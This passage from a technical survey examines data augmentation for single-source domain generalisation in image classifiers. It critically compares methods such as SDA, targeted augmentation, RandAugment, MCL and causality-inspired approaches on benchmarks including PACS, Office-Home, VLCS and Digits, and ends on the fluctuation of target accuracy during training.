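2. For each augmentation on a list, train the network to predict the domain from augmented training images, and record its accuracy on the validation set.
3. Select the augmentation with the lowest domain accuracy, averaged over five runs, along with any others within its standard error.

Plain training then uses the selected augmentations. The ten augmentations on the list were brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, rotation, translation, scaling, shearing, and vertical and horizontal flips.

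SDA needs at least two training domains. With only one, the domain classifier is always right whatever the image, so all augmentations score the same. Low domain accuracy also does not prove that an augmentation is useful, since blacking out every image would hide the domain completely. Ilse and colleagues had to choose the range of each augmentation so that it did not destroy the image.

SDA was tested on Rotated MNIST, Coloured MNIST and PACS. In Rotated MNIST, each domain contains MNIST digits at one of four angles (0°, 30°, 60° or 90°). For Rotated MNIST and PACS, models were trained on three domains and tested on the fourth, and the table gives averages over the four choices of test domain. Coloured MNIST has two training domains and one test domain.

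| | Rotated MNIST | Coloured MNIST | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected augmentations | Rotation | Hue, translation | Brightness, contrast, saturation, hue |
| Domain accuracy, selected | 64.7% | 50.00% | 96.0–96.5% |
| Domain accuracy, others | 88.8–99.0% | 50.00–50.41% | 96.5–97.0% |
| Test accuracy, plain training | 85.7% | 17.1% | 67.1% |
| Test accuracy, selected augmentations | 95.9% | 74.1% | 74.9% |
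| Test accuracy, all ten augmentations | 70.5% | 65.4% | 58.8% |

SDA worked as intended on Rotated MNIST, where the domains differ mainly in angle and the list contained rotation. It also distinguished between strengths of rotation. In one test, domain accuracy was 92.6% with rotations of up to 15° in either direction and 51.7% with rotations over the full circle.

The other two selections are much less convincing. In Coloured MNIST, the data are generated in such a way that even the best possible classifier would identify an image's domain correctly only 52.5% of the time, so the algorithm had almost nothing to measure. It selected hue and rejected rotation on a difference of about 0.002 percentage points. Hue was a good choice, and the resulting accuracy of 74.1% is close to the 75% that digit shape allows, but the selection could easily have been luck.

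On PACS, the domain classifier was at least 96% accurate with every augmentation. Brightness was among the augmentations selected, and horizontal flips missed selection by 0.08 percentage points. Ilse and colleagues also based the selection on the average over all four experiments, so images from each test domain influenced it. Yet the selected colour changes helped, especially on sketches, where accuracy rose from 54.1% to 72.2%. An augmentation can evidently make the object classifier rely less on colour even when another network can still recognise the domain, so how well it hides the domain only partly indicates how much it helps.

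On every dataset, using all ten augmentations was worse than using only the selected ones, and on two datasets it was also worse than plain training. Ilse and colleagues think some combinations destroy the features that identify the class.

A simulation with linear regression suggests why adding noise can help even when some of the wrong features are chosen. Five of the ten input features depended on the domain and five on the label, and the researchers added random noise to varying numbers of each. When they added noise to all five domain features and no label features, the error fell to that of a model without the domain features. With noise on at least three domain features, the error stayed below that of plain regression, even when some label features also received noise. However, the researchers knew which features depended on the domain and which on the label.

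### Training on one distortion and testing on another

Rotated MNIST is a favourable case because the list contained exactly the right augmentation. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested training with the wrong distortion, or with many distortions but not the right one. They sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, and trained a standard network from scratch on distorted versions.

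Networks trained on one distortion were better than people at recognising objects under that distortion, but this skill often did not extend to other distortions. Uniform noise adds a random amount to the brightness of each pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one performed close to chance, about 6%, on the other.

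Training on more distortions did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on all the distortions except one, leaving out uniform noise in one case and salt-and-pepper noise in the other. Each network did well on the eight distortions it had trained on, but accuracy on the missing noise was about 11% to 14%, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on that noise.

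The experiment left out only two distortions, both types of noise, and noise was especially hard for the networks. Training also had no alignment term, so aligning the clean and distorted images might have helped. The results do show that training on several distortions does not automatically make a network robust to a new one. People are a useful benchmark because they coped with most distortions better than networks trained on ordinary photographs. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) uses the same collection of about 83,000 human trials to compare networks with people.

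### Measuring how well an augmentation matches

If two kinds of noise can look alike to a person and be very different for a network, a useful measure of similarity should probably use the network's own features. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, define one. A *corruption*, in this literature, is a distortion that appears only in the test images. They describe any image change $t$ by the average shift it causes in the features $\hat f$ of a network with ordinary training:

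$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

The distance from an augmentation scheme to a corruption $c$ is then

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

where $A$ is a large sample of the changes that the scheme can produce. The minimum means that one close match is enough. Mintun and colleagues chose it because networks learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which is much like salt-and-pepper noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the noise had almost vanished from the mixture.

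They trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine basic operations, five geometric and four involving colour. They then tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions to CIFAR-10 images. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so schemes closer to a corruption tended to give lower error on it. Some matches are not obvious from the names. For example, sideways shifts helped with motion blur because the schemes could overlay several shifted copies of an image, which looks like blur.

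Many researchers remove the test corruptions from their augmentations to keep the test fair, but this leaves in augmentations that closely resemble those corruptions. Mintun and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark. They wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, the version of the test for larger photographs. They adjusted the strengths so that a network with default augmentation had about the same error on the old and new sets (58.1% and 57.7%). The table shows by how many percentage points other augmentation methods lowered these errors.

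| Method | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment: learned combinations of standard operations | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix: overlays of several altered copies | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian: noise in square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian performed equally well on the original benchmark, but most of Patch Gaussian's advantage disappeared on the new one. Five robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the new corruptions are probably not harder in general. The averages still depend on a few cases, since AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian performed almost the same as default augmentation without two of the ten new corruptions.

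Mintun and colleagues also found that adding dissimilar operations to a scheme did little harm if a similar one was present. This seems to conflict with the large drop that Ilse and colleagues saw with all ten augmentations. The difference may come from the strength of the augmentations, since the ten included vertical flips, full rotations and extreme changes of contrast. Using a wide range of augmentations seems to help as long as the object stays recognisable.

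The distance does not always predict the error reliably, and did so poorly for brightness changes. Calculating it also requires the corruption itself, so a single-source learner cannot calculate it for an unknown target. All the corruptions here leave the objects in place and mostly affect low-level properties such as colour, blur and noise. A pencil sketch redraws the object, so the correlations may not hold for sketches.

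### Differences between domains that are worth keeping

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) argue in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* that an augmentation should not always imitate the whole change of domain, as the good augmentations so far have done. The background of a camera-trap image differs from camera to camera, but it also shows whether the camera stands in savanna or forest. Elephants do not live in Guatemalan forests, so habitat helps to identify a blurred or half-hidden animal at any location. Habitat is therefore domain-invariant, although how often each habitat occurs varies between cameras.

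Gao and colleagues call an augmentation *targeted* if it randomises the misleading differences between domains and preserves the helpful ones. They compare it with the alternatives in a linear model with $M$ training domains and $p$ features that vary between domains. If $K$ is the extra error from ignoring all of these features, then:

- with no augmentation, or with one that changes none of these features, the expected extra error is at least $K(1-M/p)$;
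- with an augmentation that randomises all of them, it is exactly $K$, however many domains there are;
- with a targeted augmentation, it shrinks roughly as $\log M/M$ once $M$ is large enough.

These results assume unlimited images from each domain. With one domain and the 505 features used in the simulations, the first bound is 99.8% of $K$, so more images alone would not help much. The third result does not cover this case, because its conditions require more than 100 training domains even if only five of the features are helpful. In the simulations, targeted augmentation also helped outside the range covered by the proofs.

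The experiments on real data used a copy-and-paste augmentation. For camera traps, the researchers cut out the animal and pasted it only onto backgrounds from other cameras that had recorded the same species. For birdsong, they pasted a call into another recording from the same region and varied the volume. In both cases, they also tried a version that allowed any camera or region. The scores are macro F1 on cameras and microphones absent from training. Macro F1 combines missed and false detections and gives every species equal weight.

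| Training | Camera traps | Birdsong |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Backgrounds from anywhere | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Backgrounds from matching habitats | 36.5 | 37.8 |

Preserving habitat added 1.8 points for camera traps and 4.1 for birdsong. The unrestricted version still did much better than no augmentation, although the theory predicts a high error for it. This resembles the simulations with few examples and few domains, where randomising everything also helped. On a third dataset, tissue images from different hospitals, randomly changing the stain colour raised tumour detection accuracy at new hospitals to 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best alternative.

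The gains were smaller with CLIP, a large model already trained on images and text. For camera traps, targeted augmentation raised CLIP's score from 43.5 to 45.5. Both scores were well above the best result without CLIP.

This evidence supports choosing augmentations with knowledge of the task, but the learners had much more than a single source domain to learn from. The camera-trap data came from 243 training cameras, and records of which species appeared at each one were used as a guide to habitat. With images from only one camera, there would be no other backgrounds to paste. The test domains were also similar in kind to the training domains, such as more cameras or another hospital, and this is an easier change than going from photographs to sketches.

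### Does the network really become invariant?

The tests above mostly measure accuracy, but a network can classify every altered copy correctly without representing the copies alike. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, measured this difference on handwritten digits rotated by multiples of 90°. They left out the digit 9, which looks like a 6 when upside down.

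The experiment compared three networks, all trained with rotated images. The first had rotation invariance built into its first layer. The second had ordinary layers, so it could learn invariance only from the data. The third had ordinary layers and an extra loss, half the squared distance between the outputs for an image and its rotated copy. This is an alignment loss, although it acts on the class scores rather than the representation. The last column of the table compares *saliency maps*, which show how strongly each pixel influences the decision. A similarity of 1 means the network uses the same parts of the digit in every orientation.

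| Network | Accuracy | Output distance | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in invariance | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation only | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Augmentation and alignment | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The first two networks were almost equally accurate, but the second had learned separate features for each orientation. Moskalev and colleagues report that this kind of invariance deteriorates quickly when the input distribution shifts. The aligned network's invariance held even under a severe shift. This is evidence for using the alignment term, which plain augmentation lacks.

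However, alignment cost more than six percentage points of accuracy. Moskalev and colleagues attribute this to a loss of sensitivity to changes of every kind, including those that distinguish one digit from another. They analyse a linear network $Wx$ and a single image. If $\epsilon$ is the difference between the image and its rotated copy, minimising the alignment loss alone gives

$$W(t)=W(0)\exp(-\epsilon\epsilon^{\top}t)$$

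after training time $t$. The network gradually stops responding to changes along $\epsilon$, while its response in perpendicular directions stays the same. The formula proves only that the strongest response cannot grow. With many images, though, the differences $\epsilon$ point in many directions, and removing them all could weaken the response to useful features too. Their experiments on nonlinear networks also showed reduced sensitivity.

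The later study *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) found learned invariance to be more durable. It measures how much a network's outputs vary over all transformed copies of an input. For small two-layer networks trained with augmentation on MNIST, this variation did not increase significantly on a completely different dataset. The study also suggests that invariance is harder to learn from data when a model has more parameters, and that nonlinear models need more data to learn it. Moskalev and colleagues used five-layer networks, which may explain some of the disagreement, but the two studies also measured invariance differently. Both examined simple transformations that the researchers had chosen in advance.

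Even a direct measurement of invariance can be hard to interpret, because a representation can contain features that vary under augmentation without the classifier using them. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that adds coordinates to a network's representation without changing its predictions or accuracy. On STL-10, a set of photographs, the added coordinates made the representation less invariant, by 0.2300 on the study's scale for colour changes and by 0.2314 for cropping and resizing. Accuracy in a new domain therefore does not reveal how invariant the representation is.

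## Accuracy on Digits, PACS, Office-Home and VLCS

Researchers usually compare single-source methods by accuracy on a public benchmark. They train a network on one of the benchmark's domains, test it on the others and report the average. Compared with the experiments with known factors, these benchmarks involve changes closer to those a deployed classifier would meet, but the scores are harder to interpret.

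### The four benchmarks

| Benchmark | Usual source | Targets | Classes | Usual backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | MNIST | SVHN, MNIST-M, SYN, USPS | 10 | Small convolutional network |
| PACS | Photo | Art, Cartoon, Sketch | 7 | AlexNet or ResNet-18 |
| Office-Home | Real-world | Art, Clipart, Product | 65 | ResNet-18 |
| VLCS | PASCAL VOC | LabelMe, Caltech-101, SUN09 | 5 | ResNet-18 |

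AlexNet is an early network with five convolutional layers, and ResNet-18 is a later one with 18 layers. Both are normally pretrained on ImageNet.

Training for Digits uses the first 10,000 MNIST images, about 1,000 per digit. The other benchmarks have fewer images per class. Zhang and colleagues count 9,991 images in PACS and about 15,500 in Office-Home, each across four domains. An average domain has about 360 images per class in PACS and 60 in Office-Home.

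*Humanoid-inspired Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the digit collections differ. MNIST and USPS contain handwriting, SVHN contains house numbers photographed from the street, SYN contains computer-generated digits, and MNIST-M varies the colour and background of MNIST digits. Changing the colour, contrast and noise of an image imitates some of these differences, and shearing imitates slanted writing. No common augmentation adds the neighbouring digits that appear in many SVHN photographs.

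PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Common augmentations can imitate the differences in colour and texture between these domains, but not what an artist omits or exaggerates. In *Meta-causal Learning for Single Domain Generalization*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) measured how much each type of augmentation contributes to their method. They used 12 photometric augmentations, such as brightness changes and added noise, and four geometric ones, such as rotation. Training on photographs with four photometric augmentations gave an average accuracy of 51.67% on the other three domains, compared with 43.34% for the four geometric ones and 59.60% for all 16 together. With sketches as the source, the geometric augmentations did slightly better than the photometric ones (52.74% against 50.35%), presumably because a sketch has little colour to change.

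The variety of operations also matters. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-inspired Latent Feature Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization*, compared two sets of three operations on PACS. Both sets contained rotation and salt-and-pepper noise, and the third operation was either solarising, which inverts bright pixels, or a second kind of noise. All three methods they tested did worse with the set that had two kinds of noise.

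In Office-Home, the source domain contains ordinary photographs of everyday objects. Clipart simplifies the objects much as cartoons do, and Art contains paintings and other artworks. Product images are photographs too, but most show the object alone on a plain background, and standard colour and geometric operations cannot remove a background.

All four VLCS domains consist of photographs, and they differ mainly in which scenes they show and how they frame the objects. Caltech-101 images usually have one object in the centre, while LabelMe and SUN09 scenes are more cluttered. Cropping can imitate some of the difference in framing, but changing colours imitates very little of the difference between domains.

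### Where augmentation helps and where it hurts

Cho and colleagues report the following average target accuracies, with AlexNet as the backbone for PACS. They copied the M-ADA and L2D scores for Digits and PACS from the original papers.

| Training | Augmentation | Digits | PACS | Office-Home | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 49.29 | 46.39 | 53.90 | 76.87 |
| RandAugment | Random | 73.98 | 55.59 | 50.01 | 72.44 |
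| M-ADA | Adversarial | 59.49 | 51.00 | 53.29 | 73.38 |
| L2D | Trained generator | 74.46 | 55.24 | 54.03 | 72.87 |
| PDEN | Trained generators | 74.77 | 56.06 | 54.34 | 77.39 |

Every method beats plain training on Digits and PACS. On Office-Home and VLCS, the largest gain over plain training is about half a percentage point, and RandAugment loses about four points on each. RandAugment is within a point of PDEN on Digits and PACS but four to five points behind it on Office-Home and VLCS. PDEN's constraints on its generated images may explain the larger gap, although these scores cannot isolate their effect.

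The averages hide large differences between targets. The next table gives the change from plain training, in percentage points.

| Method | PACS: Art | PACS: Cartoon | PACS: Sketch | Office-Home: Art | Office-Home: Clipart | Office-Home: Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | −0.3 | +4.7 | +23.1 | −9.7 | +5.3 | −7.1 |
| M-ADA | +4.5 | +1.4 | +7.9 | +1.6 | +0.2 | −3.6 |
| L2D | +1.8 | +8.3 | +16.4 | +1.2 | +1.6 | −2.4 |
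| PDEN | +3.0 | +3.0 | +23.0 | +0.6 | +3.2 | −2.5 |

About five sixths of RandAugment's net gain on PACS comes from sketches, and it does not improve accuracy on paintings. With a vision transformer, a different type of network, RandAugment also helped much more on sketches, where accuracy rose from 32.27% to 54.98%, than on paintings, where it rose from 58.42% to 61.10%.

On Office-Home, every method raises accuracy on Clipart and lowers it on Product. One explanation is that sketches and clipart lack the colours and fine textures of photographs, so a network does better on them if augmentation has trained it to rely on outlines. Product images keep those colours and textures, so augmentation may make the network rely less on evidence that would still have worked, like the coat colour of a breed in the earlier table of four kinds of factor.

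Having few images per class may add to the damage, since the best augmentation strength in Cubuk and colleagues' tests rose with the number of training images. A model learning to distinguish 65 kinds of object from about 60 images of each may need milder augmentation than one learning to distinguish seven kinds from several hundred images of each.

### Does the size of the gap explain the failures?

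Office-Home and VLCS might simply be too far from their source domains for augmentation to bridge the gap. To measure this, Cho and colleagues use the optimal-transport dataset distance, which Alvarez-Melis and Fusi introduced. It compares two labelled datasets $A$ and $B$ by finding the cheapest way to match their examples:

$$d(A,B)^2=\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\lVert x-x'\rVert^2+W_2^2\big(P_A(X\mid y),\,P_B(X\mid y')\big)\Big]$$

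Here $\pi$ is a plan that pairs each labelled image $(x,y)$ from $A$ with images $(x',y')$ from $B$, leaving no image in either set unmatched. The first term is the squared distance between the two images. The second compares their classes using $W_2^2$, the lowest average squared distance over all ways of matching the images of class $y$ in $A$ with those of class $y'$ in $B$. A user may compute the distances from pixels or from a network's features.

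Suppose each domain has one picture of a cow and one of a camel, each described only by its brightness. The cow has brightness 2 in the source and 3 in the target, and the camel has 8 and 9. The best plan pairs cow with cow and camel with camel. For each pair, the images add 1 and the classes add 1, so the squared distance is 2.

Swapping the two labels in the target leaves the squared distance at 2, because the formula depends only on what the classes look like, not on their names. A classifier that was always right would now always be wrong. The distance can therefore be small even when the relation between features and labels has reversed, which is the change that domain invariance rules out.

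The following table sets the distances, in thousands, beside the accuracies.

| Benchmark | Target | Distance | Plain training | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | USPS | 0.92 | 76.94 | 87.94 |
| Digits | MNIST-M | 2.65 | 52.72 | 77.15 |
| Digits | SYN | 2.75 | 39.65 | 73.65 |
| Digits | SVHN | 3.46 | 27.83 | 57.76 |
| PACS | Art | 13.37 | 54.43 | 54.17 |
| PACS | Cartoon | 29.52 | 42.74 | 47.48 |
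| PACS | Sketch | 49.94 | 42.02 | 65.11 |
| Office-Home | Clipart | 19.29 | 40.19 | 45.47 |
| Office-Home | Art | 19.53 | 52.78 | 43.10 |
| Office-Home | Product | 20.63 | 68.73 | 61.67 |
| VLCS | Caltech-101 | 10.14 | 97.30 | 93.18 |
| VLCS | SUN09 | 11.77 | 74.25 | 66.56 |
| VLCS | LabelMe | 11.79 | 59.06 | 57.58 |

On Digits, as Cho and colleagues point out, accuracy falls as the target domain gets farther from the training domain, with and without augmentation. The same pattern holds on PACS without augmentation, but RandAugment partly reverses it by making sketches, the most distant target, the easiest. On Office-Home, the three distances are almost equal, but accuracy without augmentation ranges from 40% to 69% and is highest on the most distant target. On VLCS, SUN09 and LabelMe are equally far from PASCAL VOC, but accuracy on them differs by 15 points.

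Comparing the benchmarks gives even less support to the idea that large gaps cause the failures. RandAugment raises average accuracy by 24.7 points on Digits (average distance 2.45), lowers it by 4.4 points on VLCS (11.23) and 3.9 points on Office-Home (19.82), and raises it by 9.2 points on PACS (30.94). If large gaps were the cause, augmentation should have failed on PACS before it failed on VLCS or Office-Home.

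This argument assumes that the distances are comparable across benchmarks, and they may not be. Enlarging a picture from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels by repeating each pixel multiplies squared pixel distances by 49 without changing what the picture shows. The number of classes also matters, because the class term depends on how finely the labels divide the images, and 60 images is a small sample for estimating a class's distribution. The comparison between Digits and the rest is therefore close to meaningless, and the comparison among the three photographic benchmarks is safer but still rough. The evidence within PACS and Office-Home doesn't depend on comparing distances across benchmarks, since each benchmark has one source and one set of classes.

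Distance also doesn't measure the direction of a shift. Cho and colleagues found that random augmentation often moves MNIST further from its original state than the 0.92 between MNIST and USPS. An augmented digit can therefore be further from the original than a USPS digit is, without looking any more like a USPS digit.

Whether RandAugment helps seems to depend more on the kind of domain shift than on its size. In the three photographic benchmarks, it raises accuracy on sketches, cartoons and clipart, which all simplify colour and texture, and lowers it on the six targets made up of paintings or photographs. However, the first three are also the only targets where plain training scores below 50%, so augmentation may help where there is more room for improvement.

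USPS started at 76.94% and still gained 11 points. Cho and colleagues also tested ResNet-18 on camera-trap images from three unfamiliar locations. Plain training scored 22.9% at two of them. RandAugment raised one of these to 36.4% but lowered the other to 20.4%, and it lowered the third location from 15.9% to 12.8%. A low starting score therefore does not guarantee a gain, and differences between the locations must matter too. With so few targets, though, the idea that gains depend on the kind of change is still a conjecture formed after seeing the scores.

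Augmentation can improve accuracy on Office-Home. Zhang and colleagues used each of its four domains as the source in turn and averaged the results, again with ResNet-18. Plain training reached 43.60%, the adversarial method of Volpi and colleagues 44.75%, AdvST, which learns the settings of standard operations, 52.60%, and Zhang and colleagues' own method 54.38%. These averages are not comparable with the results for the real-world source alone, but AdvST's nine-point gain over plain training suggests that the result depends more on the choice and strength of the edits than on the benchmark.

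### Methods inspired by causality

Several methods use causal models to decide which differences a network should ignore. MCL, by Chen and colleagues, aims to identify the edits that best describe the difference between an image and the source domain. It first uses 16 operations to produce an altered image $\bar{x}$. It then applies each operation $G_k$ to that image at several strengths $\theta$ from a set $\mathcal{M}$ and computes an "effect".

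$$e_k = C(H(\bar{x})) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{\theta\in\mathcal{M}} C\big(H(G_k(\bar{x};\theta))\big)$$

If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.6, and an average of 0.5 after further changes of brightness, the effect of brightness on that class is 0.1. A small network converts these effects into weights for combining 16 mappings, each trained to undo one operation. The combined mapping moves the image's features towards those of the source domain. The same steps run at test time on images from the target domain.

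Their ablation on PACS tests alignment directly. It uses ResNet-18 and averages over all four choices of source.

| Training | All four sources | Photo as source |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 54.97 | 36.99 |
| With altered images | 67.32 | 56.09 |
| With altered images and plain alignment | 63.39 | 52.02 |
| Full method | 69.86 | 59.60 |

Plain alignment lowered accuracy for every source, by about four points. Alignment helped in the study of spine scans, where the edits mostly changed appearance that carries little information about anatomy. But some of these 16 operations alter colours and details that help to recognise an object in a painting, and alignment then removes them. Chen and colleagues likewise suspect that alignment does harm without an analysis of the shift.

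The effect $e_k$ measures how sensitive the current classifier is to further editing, so it may not show how two domains differ. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C examples, the weight for Gaussian noise grew as the test images became noisier, but Gaussian noise was one of the training operations. The extra steps are also slow. Xu and colleagues measured 27.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 1.9 for a plainly trained network.

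Xu and colleagues split the representation into a "causal" and a "non-causal" half, and train the classifier to predict the label from the causal half but nothing from the non-causal half. The method then generates new features by varying the non-causal half while keeping the causal half nearly constant, and trains the network to give the right label for any combination of the two. On PACS, with ResNet-18 and all four sources, plain training reached 60.70% accuracy. Ordinary image augmentation alone raised this to 67.21%, and the full method reached 72.50%, so more than half of the gain came from augmentation.

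This split can't ensure that the "causal" half contains only causal features. If pasture predicts "cow" in the source domain, the non-causal half is not allowed to contain it, because the classifier could then predict the label from that half. Pasture must therefore go into the causal half or be discarded, and the classification loss favours keeping it. Xu and colleagues show maps in which their network attends to a house while a network with standard training attends to the trees around it, but these are selected examples.

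Tao and colleagues instead use a causal model that assumes shape is more reliable than colour or texture. Their method, HSCM, makes three versions of each image. One keeps the colours but scrambles the shapes, one uses grey patches to keep the texture, and one emphasises the object's outline. A classifier learns how much weight to give each version. The assumption about shape suits PACS well, but it would be wrong for a task such as MCOLOR, where colour is the stable feature.

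### The best recent results

The next table includes only results with the same source data and similar backbones (a small convolutional network for Digits and ResNet-18 for PACS). It leaves out parameter-averaging methods. A dash means the paper used only photographs as the source.

| Method | Year | Digits | PACS, from Photo | PACS, all four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | – | 49.29 | 42.20 | 60.70 |
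| MCL | 2023 | 78.82 | 59.60 | 69.86 |
| Progressive random convolutions | 2023 | 81.35 | 62.89 | 68.88 |
| AdvST | 2023 | 80.1 | 64.1 | 67.06 |
| Xu and colleagues | 2024 | 81.47 | 63.68 | 72.50 |
| Adversarial memory (Yan and colleagues) | 2025 | 80.5 | 59.9 | – |
| HSCM | 2025 | 81.32 | 61.00 | 71.78 |
| BiSDG | 2026 | 82.7 | 65.3 | – |

Zhang and colleagues reached 69.46% on PACS with all four sources in 2025, so the highest score in that column is still from 2024. BiSDG has the best scores in the other two columns. It leads AdvST by 1.2 points on PACS, but its accuracy on a single target has a standard deviation of 1.4 to 1.9 points over five runs.

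The ranking also depends on the benchmark. BiSDG is more than five points ahead of the adversarial memory of Yan and colleagues on PACS, but slightly behind it on DomainNet, a much larger collection with 345 classes (28.3% against 28.7%). Causality-inspired methods have no clear advantage. On Digits, the ones from 2024 and 2025 score almost the same as progressive random convolutions, which filter each image through layers with random weights.

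Accuracy can differ more between implementations of the same method than between leading methods. Cho and colleagues report 73.98% for RandAugment on Digits, while *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* reports 66.4%. On PACS, with photographs as the source and ResNet-18, the figures are 53.68% and 44.6%. Part of the reason may be that Cho and colleagues vary the number and strength of the operations during training, which they found to help, while earlier work usually fixed both.

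Differences in backbone also make scores harder to compare. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, replacing AlexNet with ResNet-18 raised RandAugment's accuracy on paintings from 54.17% to 65.64% but lowered its PACS average from 55.59% to 53.68%. Subtracting a fixed number of points for the newer backbone therefore cannot make new scores comparable with old ones.

### Accuracy and invariance

Even a fair comparison of accuracies would not show which invariance a network has learned. Domain invariance concerns each value of the representation separately, whereas accuracy averages over all of them, so either can change without the other.

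Suppose a representation records the outline of an animal and whether that outline is clear. The classifier is right for 99% of clear outlines and 60% of vague ones, in both photographs and sketches. If 90% of photographs and 30% of sketches have clear outlines, accuracy is 95.1% on photographs and 71.7% on sketches. The representation is still domain-invariant, and accuracy drops because a larger share of sketches are hard to recognise.

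Accuracy can also stay constant while the relation between representation and class changes. For example, a representation might have two equally common values, $a$ and $b$, each of which indicates the correct class 90% of the time in photographs. In sketches, $a$ indicates the correct class every time and $b$ only 80% of the time. Accuracy is 90% in both domains, but the representation isn't domain-invariant.

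High accuracy on sketches is still evidence that a network uses features that work on them. It doesn't show whether the network has discarded the misleading features or kept them and given them little weight, which could matter on a third domain. It also doesn't show that alignment is responsible for the accuracy. Yan and colleagues' method uses no alignment loss, yet it scores higher on Digits than MCL, which uses one.

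The benchmarks would allow a more direct test because their target images have labels. A researcher could freeze the feature extractor, fit one classifier to photographs and another to sketches, and compare them on new sketches. In the example with vague outlines, both would do equally well. If the classifier fitted to sketches did much better, and class frequencies did not explain the gap, the representation would contain features whose relation to the label had changed.

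## Fluctuating test accuracy during training, and two remedies

Benchmark tables report a network's accuracy at one moment, usually the end of training. When researchers also test the network on the target domains during training, its accuracy there often rises and falls by several percentage points, while its accuracy on source images barely changes. Cho and Lee observed this mid-training fluctuation with their own augment-and-align method, and Cho and colleagues call it universal among augmentation-based methods. Researchers who have only a single source domain can't detect it, because they have no target images to test on.

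### How to measure it

Suppose a researcher tests the network on one target domain at $n$ stages of training and gets accuracies $a_1,\dots,a_n$ with average $\bar a$. The fluctuation is their variance:

$$V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(a_t-\bar a)^2$$

For accuracies of 60%, 64%, 58% and 62%, the average is 61% and the variance is $(1+9+9+1)/4=5$. The square root, about 2.2 percentage points, is a typical distance from the average.

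Cho and Lee train a series of image generators and test the network after each one. They count only the results after the fifth generator, when accuracy starts to fluctuate. On PACS and Office-Home they stop at 20 generators, which leaves 15 measurements per curve. Cho and colleagues measure accuracy every ten epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images), or about 20 times in a PACS run.

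One of this measure's two weaknesses is that it does not distinguish fluctuation from a trend. For example, accuracies of 57, 59, 61, 63 and 65% rise steadily, but their variance is 8. Cho and Lee report that augmentation on Office-Home first helped and then led to a sharp decline, so part of the high variance there probably comes from a steady loss of accuracy.

The other weakness is the small number of measurements. Even if 15 measurements were independent, the standard error of their variance would be more than a third of its value, and measurements from neighbouring stages of training are not independent. Both papers report each variance without an error estimate. A fall in variance of a quarter on one target is therefore weak evidence, although a fall on nearly every target would be stronger.

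### Choosing which network to keep

Training produces many candidate networks, and the usual way to choose one is to keep the network with the best accuracy on held-out source images. This works only if the networks that do well on the source domain also do well on the target domain.

Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, tested this for training on several source domains. In one benchmark, they used camera-trap images from four locations, with each location in turn used for testing and the other three for training. At regular intervals during training, they measured accuracy on held-out images from the training locations and on images from the test location. They then computed the rank correlation between the two accuracies, which is 1 if both rank the stages of training in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlations for the four test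 locations were 0.21, 0.12, 0.30 and 0.03, so accuracy on the training locations was almost no help in finding the best stage.

There is similar evidence for a single source. When Cho and colleagues trained on the photographs of PACS with RandAugment, the final network got 55.59% on the other three domains, while the network with the best accuracy on held-out photographs got 48.81%. This gap of about seven points is larger than the difference between most competing methods. Fluctuation may not explain all of it, though, since choosing by accuracy on held-out photographs could favour an early network that has not yet learned much from the altered images. Choosing by accuracy on a validation set of artificially altered photographs gave 54.90%.

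### Does the domain gap cause it?

Cho and Lee link the fluctuation to the difference between augmentation invariance and domain invariance. Each new generator changes which features remain after alignment, and nothing in training makes those changes suit the target domain. They argue that if the gap between source and target is large, the remaining features are less relevant to the target, and accuracy there becomes unstable.

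If so, test accuracy should fluctuate more on more distant targets. They measure a target's distance by the accuracy that plain training reaches on it, with lower accuracy meaning greater distance. The next table lists that accuracy and the variances for MDAR and RandAugment. MDAR (Multi-Domain Alignment with Redundancy reduction) is their name for the augment-and-align method with three generators described earlier. The RandAugment variances come from Cho and colleagues.

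| Benchmark | Target | Accuracy, plain training | Variance, MDAR | Variance, RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Art | 54.43 | 3.39 | 2.23 |
| PACS | Cartoon | 42.74 | 5.22 | 4.81 |
| PACS | Sketch | 42.02 | 7.23 | 5.01 |
| Digits | USPS | 76.94 | 3.48 | 1.49 |
| Digits | MNIST-M | 52.72 | 2.56 | 1.04 |
| Digits | SYN | 39.65 | 2.36 | 1.05 |
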